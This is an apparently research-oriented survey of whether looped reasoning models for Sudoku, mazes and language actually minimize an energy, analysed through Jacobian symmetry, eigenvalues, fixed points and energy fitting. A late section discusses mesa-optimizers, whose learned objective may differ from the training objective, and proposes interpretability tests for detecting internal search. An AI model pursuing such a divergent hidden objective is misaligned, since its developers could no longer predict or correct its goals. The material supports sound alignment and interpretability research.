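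How much asymmetry is tolerable depends on the use. A diffusion model can have a non-gradient part without changing the density of its images, but in a frictionless simulation the errors from a non-gradient part can accumulate over millions of steps. Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti recommend keeping a conservative model and using direct force predictions alongside it to save time. Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Smooth and Expressive Interatomic Potentials for Physical Property Prediction*, propose testing whether networks that predict forces conserve energy in simulations. Among the models that passed, lower error on held-out data was a better guide to accurate predictions of physical properties.

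## Looped and recurrent reasoning models

A looped transformer can learn gradient descent when its training task is a minimization problem. Solving puzzles and writing text are not such tasks, so claiming that looped models minimize an objective when they do these things requires separate evidence.

### Regression inside the prompt

In *in-context linear regression*, each prompt lists n examples (xᵢ, yᵢ) that follow a hidden rule yᵢ = w* · xᵢ, and then a query x for which the model must predict w* · x. The rule changes from prompt to prompt, so the model can't memorize it. One way to find it is to minimize the squared error on the examples,

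E(w) = (1/2n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − w · xᵢ)².

Gatmiry and colleagues (2024), in *Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent for In-context Learning?*, showed how a looped transformer can do this with *linear* attention, which leaves out the exponentials and the normalization of ordinary attention. The token for example i holds xᵢ and a number rᵢ that starts at yᵢ. Each loop changes these numbers by

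rⱼ → rⱼ − (1/n) Σᵢ (xⱼ · Axᵢ) rᵢ,

where A is a learned matrix, xⱼ · Axᵢ is the match between two tokens, and rᵢ is the value that token i offers. Suppose that rᵢ = yᵢ − w · xᵢ for some w, which is true at the start with w = 0. After the loop it is true again, with

w → w + (1/n) A Σᵢ rᵢxᵢ = w − A∇E(w).

Each loop is therefore a step of preconditioned gradient descent on E, although w appears nowhere in the state. The query's number starts at 0 and follows the same rule, so it always equals −w · x, the current prediction with its sign reversed. With the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), the query 3 and A = 0.3, the loops run like this:

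| Loop | r for (1, 2) | r for (2, 4) | Query's number | Implied w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | −4.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.25 | −5.625 | 1.875 |
| 3 | 0.031 | 0.063 | −5.906 | 1.969 |

The correct answer is 6. The two examples influence each other equally, because their part of the Jacobian has rows (0.85, −0.3) and (−0.3, 0.4), with the same off-diagonal entries. The examples change the query's number, but the query doesn't change theirs, so the whole state would fail the symmetry test, as momentum did, even though w descends E at every loop.

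Training chooses A. Each loop multiplies the error w* − w by I − AS, where S is the average of xᵢxᵢᵀ over the examples. If A were the inverse of S, one loop would solve the problem, but S varies between prompts and A does not. According to the summary in *Context Collapse* (2026), Gatmiry and colleagues proved that the best A is close to the inverse of the covariance of the distribution the examples are drawn from, and that the gap shrinks as prompts get longer. For a special case, they also proved *gradient dominance*, meaning the training loss has a slope wherever it is above its minimum, so training can't stall at a worse solution.

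However, their bound on the final loss was no better than what a single gradient step achieves, as *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (2025) points out. The same paper proves that the optimal looped model beats the single layer with two or more loops, and that its loss becomes arbitrarily small if the number of loops grows like the logarithm of the input's dimension.

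This is a clear case of learned descent, mainly because the right answer minimizes a known function and the prompt contains all the data needed to compute that function's gradient. The architecture also helps. In the 2025 proof, training adjusts only A, so every update the model could learn already had the form w − A∇E(w), and training only had to find a good preconditioner. *Context Collapse* also reviews experiments in which looped transformers matched the accuracy of much deeper ones on sparse regression, decision trees and small neural networks, but accuracy alone does not identify the algorithm a model uses.

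### Puzzle solvers and spurious fixed points

Two small looped models from 2025 were designed to solve puzzles. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) of Guan Wang and colleagues has a high-level state that holds the solution and a low-level state that serves as a scratchpad and updates several times for each high-level update. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) replaces HRM's two modules with one smaller network. Both are trained with *deep supervision*, which divides a long run into segments, applies the training loss after each segment, and starts the next segment from the state where the last one ended. Neither design includes an energy function for the iteration to minimize.

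The usual test for looped reasoning models is Sudoku-Extreme, a set of hard puzzles with one solution each. The models train on 1,000 puzzles and about a thousand rearranged versions of each, and a test puzzle counts as solved only if all 81 cells are right. HRM solves 55% of the test puzzles, and published figures for TRM range from about 75% to 87%.

*Energy-Based Reasoners* (Chen, Gladstone and colleagues, 2026) reports Ren and Liu's 2026 finding that HRM can settle at both correct and incorrect fixed points, and sometimes gets stuck at an incorrect one. A stable fixed point that decodes to a wrong answer is called a *spurious fixed point*. Spurious fixed points don't show whether HRM has an objective, since gradient descent also gets stuck in poor local minima. The residual is zero at both correct and spurious fixed points, so it can't distinguish them, but an energy could help to do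 so even when the solution is unknown.

*Fixed-Point Reasoners* (Movahedi, Milovanović and colleagues, 2026) makes convergence part of the model's design. The model, FPRM, has a single state and an unconstrained update, and it stops when the residual is small relative to the state. It has 7 million parameters, solves 94.2% of Sudoku-Extreme, and runs more loops on puzzles with more empty cells.

Some runs of FPRM oscillate around a fixed point instead of settling. Movahedi and colleagues respond by damping the update to

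z → ηf(z; x) + (1 − η)z,

and they reduce η whenever the residual stops improving. Damping keeps the fixed points where they were. It turns an eigenvalue λ of the Jacobian into 1 − η + ηλ, so a small enough η makes the iteration converge locally whenever every λ has a real part below 1. For example, the pair 0.5 ± i has length 1.12, so plain iteration spirals outwards. With η = 0.5 the pair becomes 0.75 ± 0.5i, which has length 0.90, and the state spirals in.

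If f is a gradient step on an energy, Jacobian eigenvalues with real parts below 1 mean that the energy curves upwards, so damping can make the iteration converge to minima but never to maxima. Damping also works just as well on iterations that spiral away from a fixed point, so a model that converges once damped may have no energy.

FPRM also gives two examples of convergence without correctness. Movahedi and colleagues compared versions with different normalization, and the residuals were similar, but accuracy in one kept improving for almost twice as much computation. Park and Rusch (2026), in *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think*, let FPRM run until it stopped by its own rule. It stopped on every puzzle, and 8.9% of the time its answer was wrong. (The rule only requires a small residual, so some of these runs may have stopped short of a true fixed point.)

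### Equilibrium Reasoners

Huang, Geng and Kolter (2026), in *Equilibrium Reasoners*, tried to make the correct fixed points easier to reach. They started from a network like TRM and changed its training in two ways. Each run begins at a random state instead of a fixed one, and each step adds a little noise:

z → z + (1 − λ)(f(z; x) − z) + βε,

where ε is Gaussian noise, λ = 0.05 is the damping and β = 0.01 is the strength of the noise. Nothing constrains f to be a gradient step.

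The resulting model, EqR, solves 86.4% of Sudoku-Extreme with 16 steps, the number used in training. It solves 93.0% with 64 steps, and 99.8% with 64 steps from each of 128 random starts. Much of the progress on this task comes from repetition itself. In the same study, an ordinary network of 42 separate blocks fitted 93.8% of its training puzzles but solved only 2.6% of new ones, while two blocks repeated 21 times solved 32.6% of new ones. Iterating a learned rule evidently helps it generalize, but an iterated rule need not minimize an objective function.

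To choose among the answers from 128 runs per puzzle, Huang and colleagues take the run with the smallest average residual over its last three steps. This works better than a majority vote for EqR once there are enough starts, but it can work worse for the TRM-style network without the new training, because the runs with the smallest residuals may have converged to spurious fixed points. The residual is therefore a learned proxy for correctness, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge, and its reliability depends on training.

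They also derive conditions under which a small residual guarantees a correct answer. If f shrinks distances by at least a factor L < 1 near a fixed point z*, then

|z − z*| ≤ |f(z) − z|/(1 − L).

For f(z) = 0.5z + 1 at z = 1.5, the residual is 0.25 and the bound is 0.25/0.5 = 0.5, which is the exact distance to the fixed point. If z* decodes to the right answer with some margin, every state close enough to z* decodes to the same answer. But the inequality holds whether or not z* is right, so a small residual near a spurious fixed point guarantees that the state is close to a wrong answer.

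Huang and colleagues describe inference in the language of optimization, as a search in which iteration descends an "internal landscape" with basins. They formally define the landscape as only the collection of stable long-run outcomes for a given input, which does not require f to have an energy. To draw it, they run the model from 512 random starts on each of 256 puzzles, project the states onto a plane, and display the residual and the task error. The update is not the gradient of either quantity. The residual can be defined for any iteration, and computing the task error requires the solution.

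Huang and colleagues' definition includes small recurrent sets, around which the state circulates without coming to rest, and no objective could explain that behavior. They did not test the Jacobian of f for symmetry or look for an energy. Their experiments show that training can place the right answers at stable fixed points and enlarge the set of starting states that lead to them, which is possible with or without an underlying objective.

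### Energy-Based Reasoners

Chen and colleagues built the energy in. Their model, the Energy-Based Reasoner or EBR, feeds the puzzle x and the state z through two transformer blocks of the kind TRM uses, and reduces the output to a single number E(z; x). The update follows the gradient of that number. The exact step first adds noise to the state and then applies

z → Π(z − α∇E(z; x)),

where Π rescales each token's part of the state to a fixed length, which puts it back on a sphere. With 1.8 million parameters the EBR solves 99.4% of Sudoku-Extreme from a single start. With five starts, choosing the answer with the lowest energy, it solves 99.9%.

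Projecting onto a sphere is compatible with descent. Among all the states on the sphere, the new one is nearest to z − α∇E(z), so it minimizes

∇E(z) · y + |y − z|²/2α

over all y on the sphere. The minimum can't exceed the value at y = z. If the curvature of E is at most L, Taylor's theorem then shows that E falls at every noiseless step with α below 1/L, until the state comes to rest. There the gradient has no component along the sphere. The projection also can't introduce spirals. Without noise, the Jacobian at a fixed point is a symmetric matrix in which each token's rows have been divided by a positive number, and all the eigenvalues of such a matrix are real.

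Chen and colleagues use α = 250 at test time and did not measure the curvature, so it is unclear whether their steps are short enough for this guarantee. The model also adds enough noise that individual steps can raise E, and "noisy descent on a sphere" describes it more accurately than "gradient descent". On Sudoku, the noise starts at 0.4 and falls to 0.05 over the run, for states whose coordinates have a typical size of 1.

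Still, the energy carries information about correctness that the residual lacks. Runs that solve the puzzle end at lower energies than runs that fail. Choosing the lowest-energy run gives a correct answer more often than choosing the best-converged run, and nearly as often as choosing with knowledge of the solution. This is more striking because the training loss depends on the decoded answers and the size of the steps, so E affects it only through the gradient of E, not through its value.

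On mazes, the same method learned an energy E that could be lower for a longer detour than for the shortest path, which was the correct answer. E is a sum of contributions from the individual cells, and Chen and colleagues noticed that cells on the path received negative contributions, so a longer path could have a lower total. They fixed this by forcing all contributions to be positive. A model that descends an objective can therefore still reach a wrong answer if the objective's minimum is wrong, as can a model without an objective if it settles at a wrong fixed point.

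### How much the energy contributes

To test whether descent matters, Chen and colleagues replaced the gradient step with a freely learned update and kept the rest of the setup the same. With a single start, accuracy fell from 98.96% to 60.05%. The 98.96% baseline is lower than the headline result of 99.4% because this comparison used a simpler version of the training. This is the most direct evidence so far that an energy helps a looped reasoner, but several things complicate it.

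The experiment used one random seed per variant. It also kept the noise, projection and other settings that Chen and colleagues had chosen for the energy model, and these may not suit a free update. Huang and colleagues found that a noise strength of 0.01 worked best for their free update, although the two scales may not be comparable. The energy model also does more computation for the same number of steps, because each gradient step needs a forward and a backward pass through the blocks, while a free update needs only the forward pass.

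Another ingredient matters even more than the energy. The training includes a *convergence loss*, which converts the average relative size r of the last steps into a score,

p = 1/(1 + exp((r − δ)/κ)),

and trains p to be near 1 if the answer is correct and near 0 if it is wrong. With the Sudoku settings, δ = 0.25 and κ = 0.05, steps of relative size 0.1 give a score of 0.95 and steps of 0.4 give 0.05. Runs with correct answers thus learn to settle, and runs with wrong answers learn to keep moving. When Chen and colleagues removed this loss and kept the energy, accuracy fell to 45.32%, lower than with a free update. They attribute the drop to overfitting when the model has no other means of deciding when to stop. Training a separate output to make that decision, as HRM and TRM do, brought accuracy back to 92.42%.

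So an energy function alone does not make a model reason well in this setup. The strong link in EBRs between converging and answering correctly comes at least partly from the convergence loss, which trains for it directly. That loss depends only on step sizes and correct answers, so a designer could add it to a looped model with any kind of update.

Models without a built-in energy also reach accuracies far above 60% when their designers tune them. The table gives the Sudoku-Extreme accuracies that Chen and colleagues report, with the number of runs per puzzle in brackets. Looped Flows, another 2026 model, refines its state by learned denoising.

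| Model | Update | One run | Several runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| EqR | free | 93.0% | 99.8% (128) |
| FPRM | free, damped | 94.2% | not reported |
| Looped Flows | learned denoising | 97.9% | 99.3% (5) |
| EBR | gradient of a learned energy | 99.4% | 99.9% (5) |

The best competing models score 94% to 98% from a single run, with about three to four times as many parameters as the EBR. Looped Flows may not be a pure counterexample, because the ideal denoiser is a gradient step by Tweedie's formula, and nobody has measured how close its denoiser comes to that ideal. The energy makes no clear difference on Maze-Hard, a set of 30 × 30 mazes, where the EBR finds the labelled path in 87.4% of mazes, FPRM in 87.0% and Looped Flows in 86.7%.

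An energy therefore seems to make these models smaller and more accurate on Sudoku, and it provides a way to rank answers. But models can reach high accuracy without one, and we can't conclude that a looped model is descending an energy just because it solves hard puzzles and its state settles.

### Flips and spirals

The eigenvalues of the Jacobian at a fixed point give more direct evidence. Park and Rusch computed them for FPRM and HRM. They used Anderson's method to find fixed points that decode to correct Sudoku solutions, then examined the slowest-decaying component of the motion near each one.

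In FPRM this component flips from one side of the fixed point to the other at nearly every step, with a median angle of 179.7 degrees. In HRM it turns slowly, by a median of 3.9 degrees each time the recurrent map runs. A flip of exactly 180 degrees corresponds to a negative real eigenvalue, which is compatible with an objective because gradient descent also produces one when its steps overshoot. An angle just short of 180 degrees would mean a complex pair of eigenvalues, but a deviation this small could also come from the numerical method. The slow turn in HRM comes from a clearly complex pair, so at those fixed points HRM's update is not gradient descent on any function in any smooth metric.

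A plot of the residual would hardly reveal this rotation. At 3.9 degrees per application, a full turn takes about 92 applications, but HRM's state typically comes close to its fixed point within about 32, after turning roughly a third of a circle. Meanwhile, the distance to the fixed point can shrink smoothly, as it would in a successful optimization.

The study doesn't measure how common such spirals are, because Park and Rusch kept only the fixed points whose slowest component oscillates. They wanted to find out whether oscillation delays convergence, and they found that it does. Removing the oscillating component once, near the fixed point, made the rest of the state settle sooner, by about as much as predicted from the Jacobian.

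A second experiment suggests that the early oscillation helps FPRM find the answer, rather than being wasted motion like the overshooting of an optimizer whose steps are too long. When Park and Rusch halved the oscillating component of the model's updates from an early point in the run, before the decoded answer had stabilized, final accuracy fell by 5.9 percentage points, though the uncertainty is large (95% interval 0.6 to 13.1). Removing a similar amount of motion in a direction that did not oscillate lowered accuracy by 1.1 points, which could be chance. Halving the oscillating component after the answer had stabilized had no effect.

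Park and Rusch's own model, the Quotient Recurrent Reasoner (QRR), can reach an answer while its state keeps moving. It represents each token's state as a list of complex numbers and decodes the answer without using their common phase. Rotating that phase doesn't change the answer, so QRR removes the rotation before measuring its residual. It solves 97.9% of Sudoku-Extreme, and only 0.1% of its halts give a wrong answer. The raw residual of such a model can stay large after the computation has finished, so a failure to converge is as hard to interpret as convergence unless we know which parts of the state affect the answer.

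Accuracy doesn't reveal which kind of motion a model has learned either. *Dynamical phase selection controls compute scaling in looped transformers* (2026) describes looped transformers with the same architecture, training objective and accuracy whose dynamics differ in kind and depend strongly on their initial weights. Some have a *fold*, where a stable and an unstable fixed point merge and vanish, which can happen under gradient descent when a valley in the energy flattens out. Others have a *Neimark–Sacker bifurcation*, where a complex pair of eigenvalues reaches absolute value 1 and the state begins to circle its fixed point. Near that fixed point the update can't be gradient descent in any smooth metric, so a model can be as accurate as the others without having an energy that its updates descend.

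### Looped language models

In the three looped language models that Blayney and colleagues found to settle, the attention patterns also become constant. These measurements show where the computation ends up and how quickly it gets there, but not whether anything improves along the way.

One of their experiments looped 12-layer models with random weights, before any training. When the model received its input again at every loop, the state converged under most arrangements of the normalization layers, but no arrangement was stable without the repeated input. A network with random weights has learned no objective, so convergence in a looped language model can come from its architecture alone and need not mean that the model is minimizing something. The trained models fit this result, since the three that settle receive their input again at every loop, while Ouro, which drifts, only carries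 its state forward. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) uses the same distinction to group eight such models.

The explanation is partly linear. For models that don't normalize the state between layers, Blayney and colleagues separate the update into a matrix A acting on the state, a term for the input, and a nonlinear remainder. Without re-reading, A is the identity, which doesn't shrink anything. With re-reading, a learned matrix mixes the state with the input, and standard random initial weights make the eigenvalues of A shorter than 1. Since the entries of A are independent, most of its eigenvalues are complex, and on its own this linear part would spiral into its fixed point. (Attention and the other nonlinear parts add to the full Jacobian, so this doesn't settle the matter for the whole block.)

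After training, the largest eigenvalue of A has magnitude 0.45 to 0.52 in three pretrained models that other researchers had converted to looping. To isolate the effect of A, Blayney and colleagues trained small models in which A multiplies the state by a number ρ. With ρ = 0.25, the state settled and perplexity stayed steady far beyond the 16 loops used in training, whereas with ρ = 1, the state kept growing and perplexity rose. Multiplication by a number is symmetric in both cases, so the difference came from the size of A, not its symmetry.

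Jonas Geiping and colleagues, who built the looped model Huginn, had seen the states of some tokens orbit or drift steadily in one direction instead of settling, particularly where a prompt required more computation. Blayney and colleagues later found this behavior to be rare. If a token's state follows a closed orbit, no function of the state can decrease at every step, because the state returns to earlier values.

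Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models*, also show that a language model's state can settle without improving its answers. They trained one-layer looped transformers to add four-digit numbers with four loops, then ran them for more. When they normalized the state after adding each update, it stayed bounded and approached an attractor, but accuracy fell. Extra layers after the loop concentrated the final states more tightly without improving the answers. When they normalized inside each residual branch instead, accuracy held up somewhat longer, but the state eventually grew without limit and accuracy collapsed.

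They penalize the magnitude of the Jacobian's largest eigenvalue and vary the number of loops during training. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the original Ouro model lost 20.47% from its peak after eight loops, while the model trained this way lost 8.26% and had a higher peak. The penalty makes fixed points stable but still allows complex eigenvalues, so it can improve convergence without bringing the model's updates any closer to gradient descent on an energy function.

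The distances and eigenvalue magnitudes that Blayney and colleagues report for trained models show that a state settles, but they would look the same for a spiral as for a descent. Measuring how far these models are from gradient descent would therefore require different data. The asymmetry error for a whole text would partly reflect the one-way attention between tokens, whatever the model has learned. The eigenvalues themselves are more informative. Because influence runs only from earlier tokens to later ones, the Jacobian is block-triangular, and its eigenvalues are those of the blocks that describe how each token's state affects itself. One could therefore look for spirals one token at a time, in matrices with a few thousand rows instead of millions.

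## From convergence to internal search

The eigenvalues of a Jacobian describe what an update map does, but not how a network computes it. Take the rule f(z) = 0.5z + 1 again. One program can halve the state and add one. Another can list candidate next states x, score each by ½(x − 2)² + ½(x − z)², and move to the one with the lowest score. From z = 0, the candidates 0, 1 and 2 score 2, 1 and 2, so the second program also moves to 1. With a fine enough list, the two programs pass through practically the same states and have the same energy. Only the second one searches, but measurements of f alone can't distinguish it from the first.

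### Two definitions of an optimizer

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through a space of candidates, such as outputs or plans, for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". The paper calls a trained network that does this a *mesa-optimizer*. Whether a network is a mesa-optimizer matters for alignment because its objective may differ from the one its developers trained it on.

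The definition responds to an objection that Daniel Filan raised in *Bottle caps aren't optimisers* (2018). Under some earlier definitions, a system is an optimizer if some quantity is much higher with the system than without it. By that standard, a bottle cap optimizes for water staying in the bottle, and Filan's liver optimizes for Filan's bank balance. A later note, *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, adds that the standard also misses real optimizers when a backup would have reached the same goal, because removing the optimizer then changes nothing. Filan wanted a definition checkable from a program's source code, and wrote in a later review that, to the best of Filan's knowledge, nobody had developed one.

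Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines optimization without requiring a search. An *optimizing system* tends to move from a broad set of starting states to a much smaller target set, and still gets there if something disturbs it on the way. Flint's first example is a program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent. If someone overwrites its estimate mid-run, it still arrives at the right number. A bottle cap doesn't qualify, because water already outside the bottle has no tendency to go back in. Convergence from many starting states does count as optimization under this definition, so every contraction qualifies, including the rotating map. Flint acknowledges that the definition is close to that of an attractor. The wiki page *Defining optimization* classes attractors as "boring optimization", since most people care about optimization that is surprising or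 impressive.

### Five claims between settling and searching

Under the definition of Hubinger and colleagues, someone who infers an optimizer from a shrinking residual needs five claims:

1. The state converges to a fixed point.
2. Some function of the state decreases along the way.
3. The update is the gradient of that function in a fixed metric.
4. The function has one form across inputs and bears on the task.
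5. The network represents the function and evaluates it to compare candidates.

Models designed to converge can fail to do so. Daulbaev, Glazkov and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning on the Simplex*, ran the public Sudoku version of FPRM. It solved 89% of 1,000 test puzzles, but none of the states it returned had a residual below 0.1% of the state's size, and the median residual was 3.1%. They conclude that FPRM typically stops at a state that is not a fixed point.

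HRM's training method assumes that the model stops changing its state once it has found the solution. Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, tested this on very easy Sudokus with only one row or even one cell missing. The model stayed at the correct answer on only about 75% of them. Sometimes it never solved the puzzle, even with a single cell missing. Training on partly solved copies of the puzzles fixed the problem.

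If the state converges, some function decreases during the iteration, so the existence of such a function adds no information beyond convergence. Hubinger and colleagues make a similar point about behavior. Even a brick maximizes an objective that equals 1 if the brick does what it actually does and 0 otherwise.

The rotating map lowers the squared distance to its fixed point at every step, yet it is not gradient descent in any smooth metric around that point. HRM, a trained network, also spirals, so we can't infer gradient descent from convergence there either.

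An update can descend an objective in a fixed metric for each input without having one objective across all inputs. For example, the layer whose W has rows (0.5, 0.3) and (0, 0.2) descends a quadratic for each input q, but its responses to q are asymmetric. An objective with one form across inputs may also be unrelated to a task. A linear layer with small, random, symmetric weights has such an objective before training.

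Even when a network has a suitable energy function, it need not evaluate that function. Hopfield's network lowers its energy E as it runs, but no unit holds the value of E. Each unit uses only its own state and the input it receives. To find out whether E has fallen, an outside observer must add up the contributions of all pairs of units. The network also never holds two states at once to compare them.

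### Search without an energy

The inference also fails in the other direction, because a system can search without following the gradient of any energy. Momentum is one example, and another is the two-unit ReLU layer whose fixed point, (0.4, 1.2), is a Nash equilibrium. A program could compute that layer's update by search, at each step scoring candidate values for z₁ with an explicit objective c₁, doing the same for z₂ with c₂, and moving each variable to its best value. The program's Jacobian has eigenvalues ±0.5i, so near the fixed point it does not follow the gradient of any energy in a smooth metric.

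A backtracking Sudoku solver is even further from descent. It fills the empty cells in order, and when it reaches a contradiction, it erases cells until it gets back to the last one with an untried digit, so the number of filled cells rises and falls. Only the solver's place in the list of all possible fillings always advances, and that measures how much of the search is done rather than how good the current grid is.

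The best-studied trained network of this kind plays Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them. The network is recurrent and learned from rewards, with no built-in planner. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) found that its plans are stored in particular channels of the hidden state. Each of these channels corresponds to a direction, and a high activation at a square means that a box there will move in that direction. The recurrent weights extend paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a path runs into an obstacle, a negative activation travels back along the path and erases it. When two paths compete, the stronger suppresses the weaker.

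Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer and compare its path activations to a learned value function. The evidence for search is good, since the network builds, prunes and chooses between candidate paths. It is less clear that the network explicitly represents an objective. The training reward subtracts 0.1 for every move, but the activations don't encode path length. The network tends to choose the shorter path because that path connects to the target first. This preference affects behavior as much as an explicit objective would, but it is hard to call it one because it exists only in the timing of the computation.

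Their explanation of the algorithm doesn't need an energy function, but the algorithm may still have one. The connections between neighbouring squares that support each other, and between rival paths that inhibit each other, could be nearly symmetric, as in Hopfield's network.

A search can also take place around a network instead of inside it. Huang and colleagues run their model from 128 random starts and keep the answer with the smallest residual. The procedure as a whole generates candidates and compares them by an explicit score, so it meets Hubinger and colleagues' definition whether or not the model's update has an energy. However, the designers wrote this search themselves, and its objective is the residual.

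### Whether implicit descent should count

Those who think descent on an implicit energy is optimization can best defend their view with Flint's square-root program. One line of the program computes the objective, (x² − 2)², but the result is never used, since the update uses only the gradient. If an optimizer had to evaluate its objective, deleting that line would turn the program into a non-optimizer without changing any of its estimates.

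Filan counts gradient ascent as optimization because each iteration improves the objective a bit, and Hubinger and colleagues count learning algorithms as optimizers. These algorithms don't need the value of the objective either. In a Hopfield network, the weights and activation functions determine E up to a constant, just as the gradient formula in Flint's program determines its objective. If E has the same form for every input, we can also use it to predict where the network will go after a disturbance and how a new input will shift its answer. Those predictions don't depend on whether the network computes E.

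This reply seems right about evaluation. If a network's update follows the gradient of an energy that meets the first four claims, the network can fairly be said to optimize its state. That doesn't mean it searches in the sense that worries alignment researchers. A gradient step uses only the slope at the current state, so it can't compare distant plans. The energy also ranks activations, which need not represent outcomes in the world. For example, the ideal denoiser descends an energy over images and does no planning about anything beyond the image.

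Hubinger and colleagues are ultimately concerned about a system that pushes toward a coherent but unsafe objective. They assume that search is enough to produce coherent objectives, but they write in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient. A network that descends an implicit energy could therefore matter for safety even if this does not count as search.

Flint describes *retargetability*, a property that comes in degrees. A system is retargetable if a tiny change can give it a new target without making it worse at reaching its target. A robot that moves a vase is retargetable because changing a few memory cells can give the vase a new destination, whereas a ball in a valley is not retargetable. A Hopfield network is somewhere in between. Changing the biases bᵢ moves the minima of E, but creating a particular new minimum may require changing many weights.

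### Tests for a particular network

One can start by checking whether the network responds symmetrically to small changes in its inputs. Asymmetric responses rule out an objective of the form φ(z) − qᵀz. Symmetric responses support such an objective but don't establish that the network evaluates it.

Nobody seems to have published this test for a looped reasoner, and it would be hard to run on FPRM. The states FPRM returns typically have a residual of about 3%, which would hide the effect of a small push. One would first have to find a true fixed point with a separate solver, as Park and Rusch did for their eigenvalues.

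Daulbaev and colleagues' model, GFPR, looks like a better subject. Its state is a probability distribution over digits and a few auxiliary symbols for each cell, and the residual fell to the limit of numerical precision on the one puzzle for which they plot it. GFPR has a fixed point whatever its weights are because, by Brouwer's theorem, every continuous map of a closed, bounded, convex set into itself has one. The theorem doesn't require the map to be a contraction or to have an energy function. A few GFPR runs settle on a stable but wrong grid.

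#### Eigenvalues

A complex pair of eigenvalues at a fixed point rules out descent in any smooth metric, as in HRM. Daulbaev and colleagues found such a pair, −0.13 ± 1.03i, for FPRM on one puzzle, at a state close to where the model stopped. That state was not a fixed point, so the result doesn't rule out a metric that varies from state to state. It does rule out every constant metric, because a constant metric would make the eigenvalues real at all states. Park and Rusch instead saw FPRM flip from side to side, but they kept only fixed points where the oscillation doesn't grow, so it isn't clear which motion is typical.

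Real eigenvalues are weaker evidence. If the Jacobian at a fixed point is diagonalisable with real eigenvalues, the update is, to first order, preconditioned descent on some quadratic, regardless of how it behaves farther from that point. Momentum methods and game solvers can have complex eigenvalues, so we can't determine whether a network searches from whether its eigenvalues are real or complex.

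Plotting the direction of the updates is easier than computing the eigenvalues. *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers* (2026) follows a toy loop with eight units as it settles. The cosine between the first update and later ones falls from 1 to −0.63 and then rises again, which the paper attributes to complex eigenvalues. In ordinary gradient descent near a minimum, with steps too short to overshoot, this cosine never becomes negative, but in preconditioned descent it can. For example, when W has rows (0.5, 0.3) and (0, 0.2), both eigenvalues are real, yet an initial residual of (−1, 2) leads to a cosine of −0.31 after three steps. A turning path is therefore a reason to compute the eigenvalues, but it doesn't show that they are complex.

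#### Fitting an energy

Another approach is to train a scalar function E on recorded trajectories and check it on new ones. *Data-Driven Free-Energy Learning from Trajectories via Structure-Preserving Exponential Time Differencing* (2026) trains a network on 20 simulated trajectories of the Allen–Cahn equation, which describes how two phases of a material separate, and validates it on separate trajectories. Even the second derivative of the energy density, the most sensitive quantity, was off by about 1.25%. The Allen–Cahn equation is a gradient flow, so this result shows that the method can work when there is an energy to find.

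A fitting procedure returns a function even when no energy function exists. *Detailed balance in large language model-driven agents* (2025) estimates a potential over the states of a language-model agent from the transitions between them. If the transitions are statistically reversible, the potential accounts for how often the agent moves in each direction between two states. If they are not, the procedure returns the ranking of states that the transitions violate least.

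For the rotating map, if the training states spread evenly in all directions, the best-fitting energy is ¼|z|². This energy falls by 59% at every step of every new trajectory, but its gradient does not account for the rotating part of each step, which is 39% of the step's squared size. A fitted energy should therefore have to predict the steps themselves, not just decrease along them, on new inputs as well as new trajectories and in a metric chosen beforehand. Success would support the first four claims, at least if the energy also separates good answers from bad ones, but it would not show that the network evaluates E.

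#### Ranking states off the path

Ren and Liu have come closest to testing a specific energy in a puzzle solver that wasn't designed to have one. They point out that the energy can't depend on the solution, since the model doesn't have it. Their candidate counts the repeats of each digit in every row, column and box of the decoded grid, so a row with three 8s contributes 2. For one puzzle, they evaluated this count on a plane through the correct fixed point and a spurious one. The spurious point lay in a shallow local minimum, and the count rose slightly on the way to the correct point before dropping to zero.

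Ren and Liu hypothesize that HRM implicitly minimizes something like this count, but they consider it premature to say that the model implements an optimization algorithm. Another reason for caution is that the count ignores the clues, so a legal grid that contradicts the puzzle has a count of zero. The count also changes only when a decoded digit changes, so its gradient is zero at almost every state and can't drive the updates. Ren and Liu also observed that HRM goes to whichever of the two fixed points is closer. The same data can therefore be explained by distance to the nearest fixed point, an objective that can be defined for any iteration with fixed points. One could separate the two explanations by starting the model in states where the conflict count and the distance predict different answers.

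#### Editing the objective

The most direct test of search is to change the supposed objective inside the network and see whether its behavior changes to match. Taufeeque and colleagues edited a Sokoban network's plan, which is close to an objective. Changing the activations in the channels for box and agent movement made the network take the intended alternative move in 88.1% of cases. Erasing what 59 path channels carried over from earlier steps cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to the 37 other channels cut it by 10.5%, while doing so to 37 randomly chosen path channels cut it by 41.3%.

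These experiments show that the plan controls the moves. To edit the objective, one would change what makes a plan good, such as the activation that marks a target square, without changing the plan itself, and then check whether the network builds a new plan to match. Taufeeque and colleagues took a step in this direction when they used the network's tendency to choose whichever path connects first to make it take the longer of two paths.

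If editing the objective changed the plans as predicted on levels the experimenters had not used to find that objective, this would be strong evidence that the network represents the objective and uses it to choose. A failed edit would be harder to interpret, because the objective might exist only in the observer's description, or the edit might have missed part of the representation or damaged the network. The experiment is simpler in a model with a built-in energy E, such as the EBR, because one can add a penalty to E and check whether the answers move to states where E plus the penalty is low.
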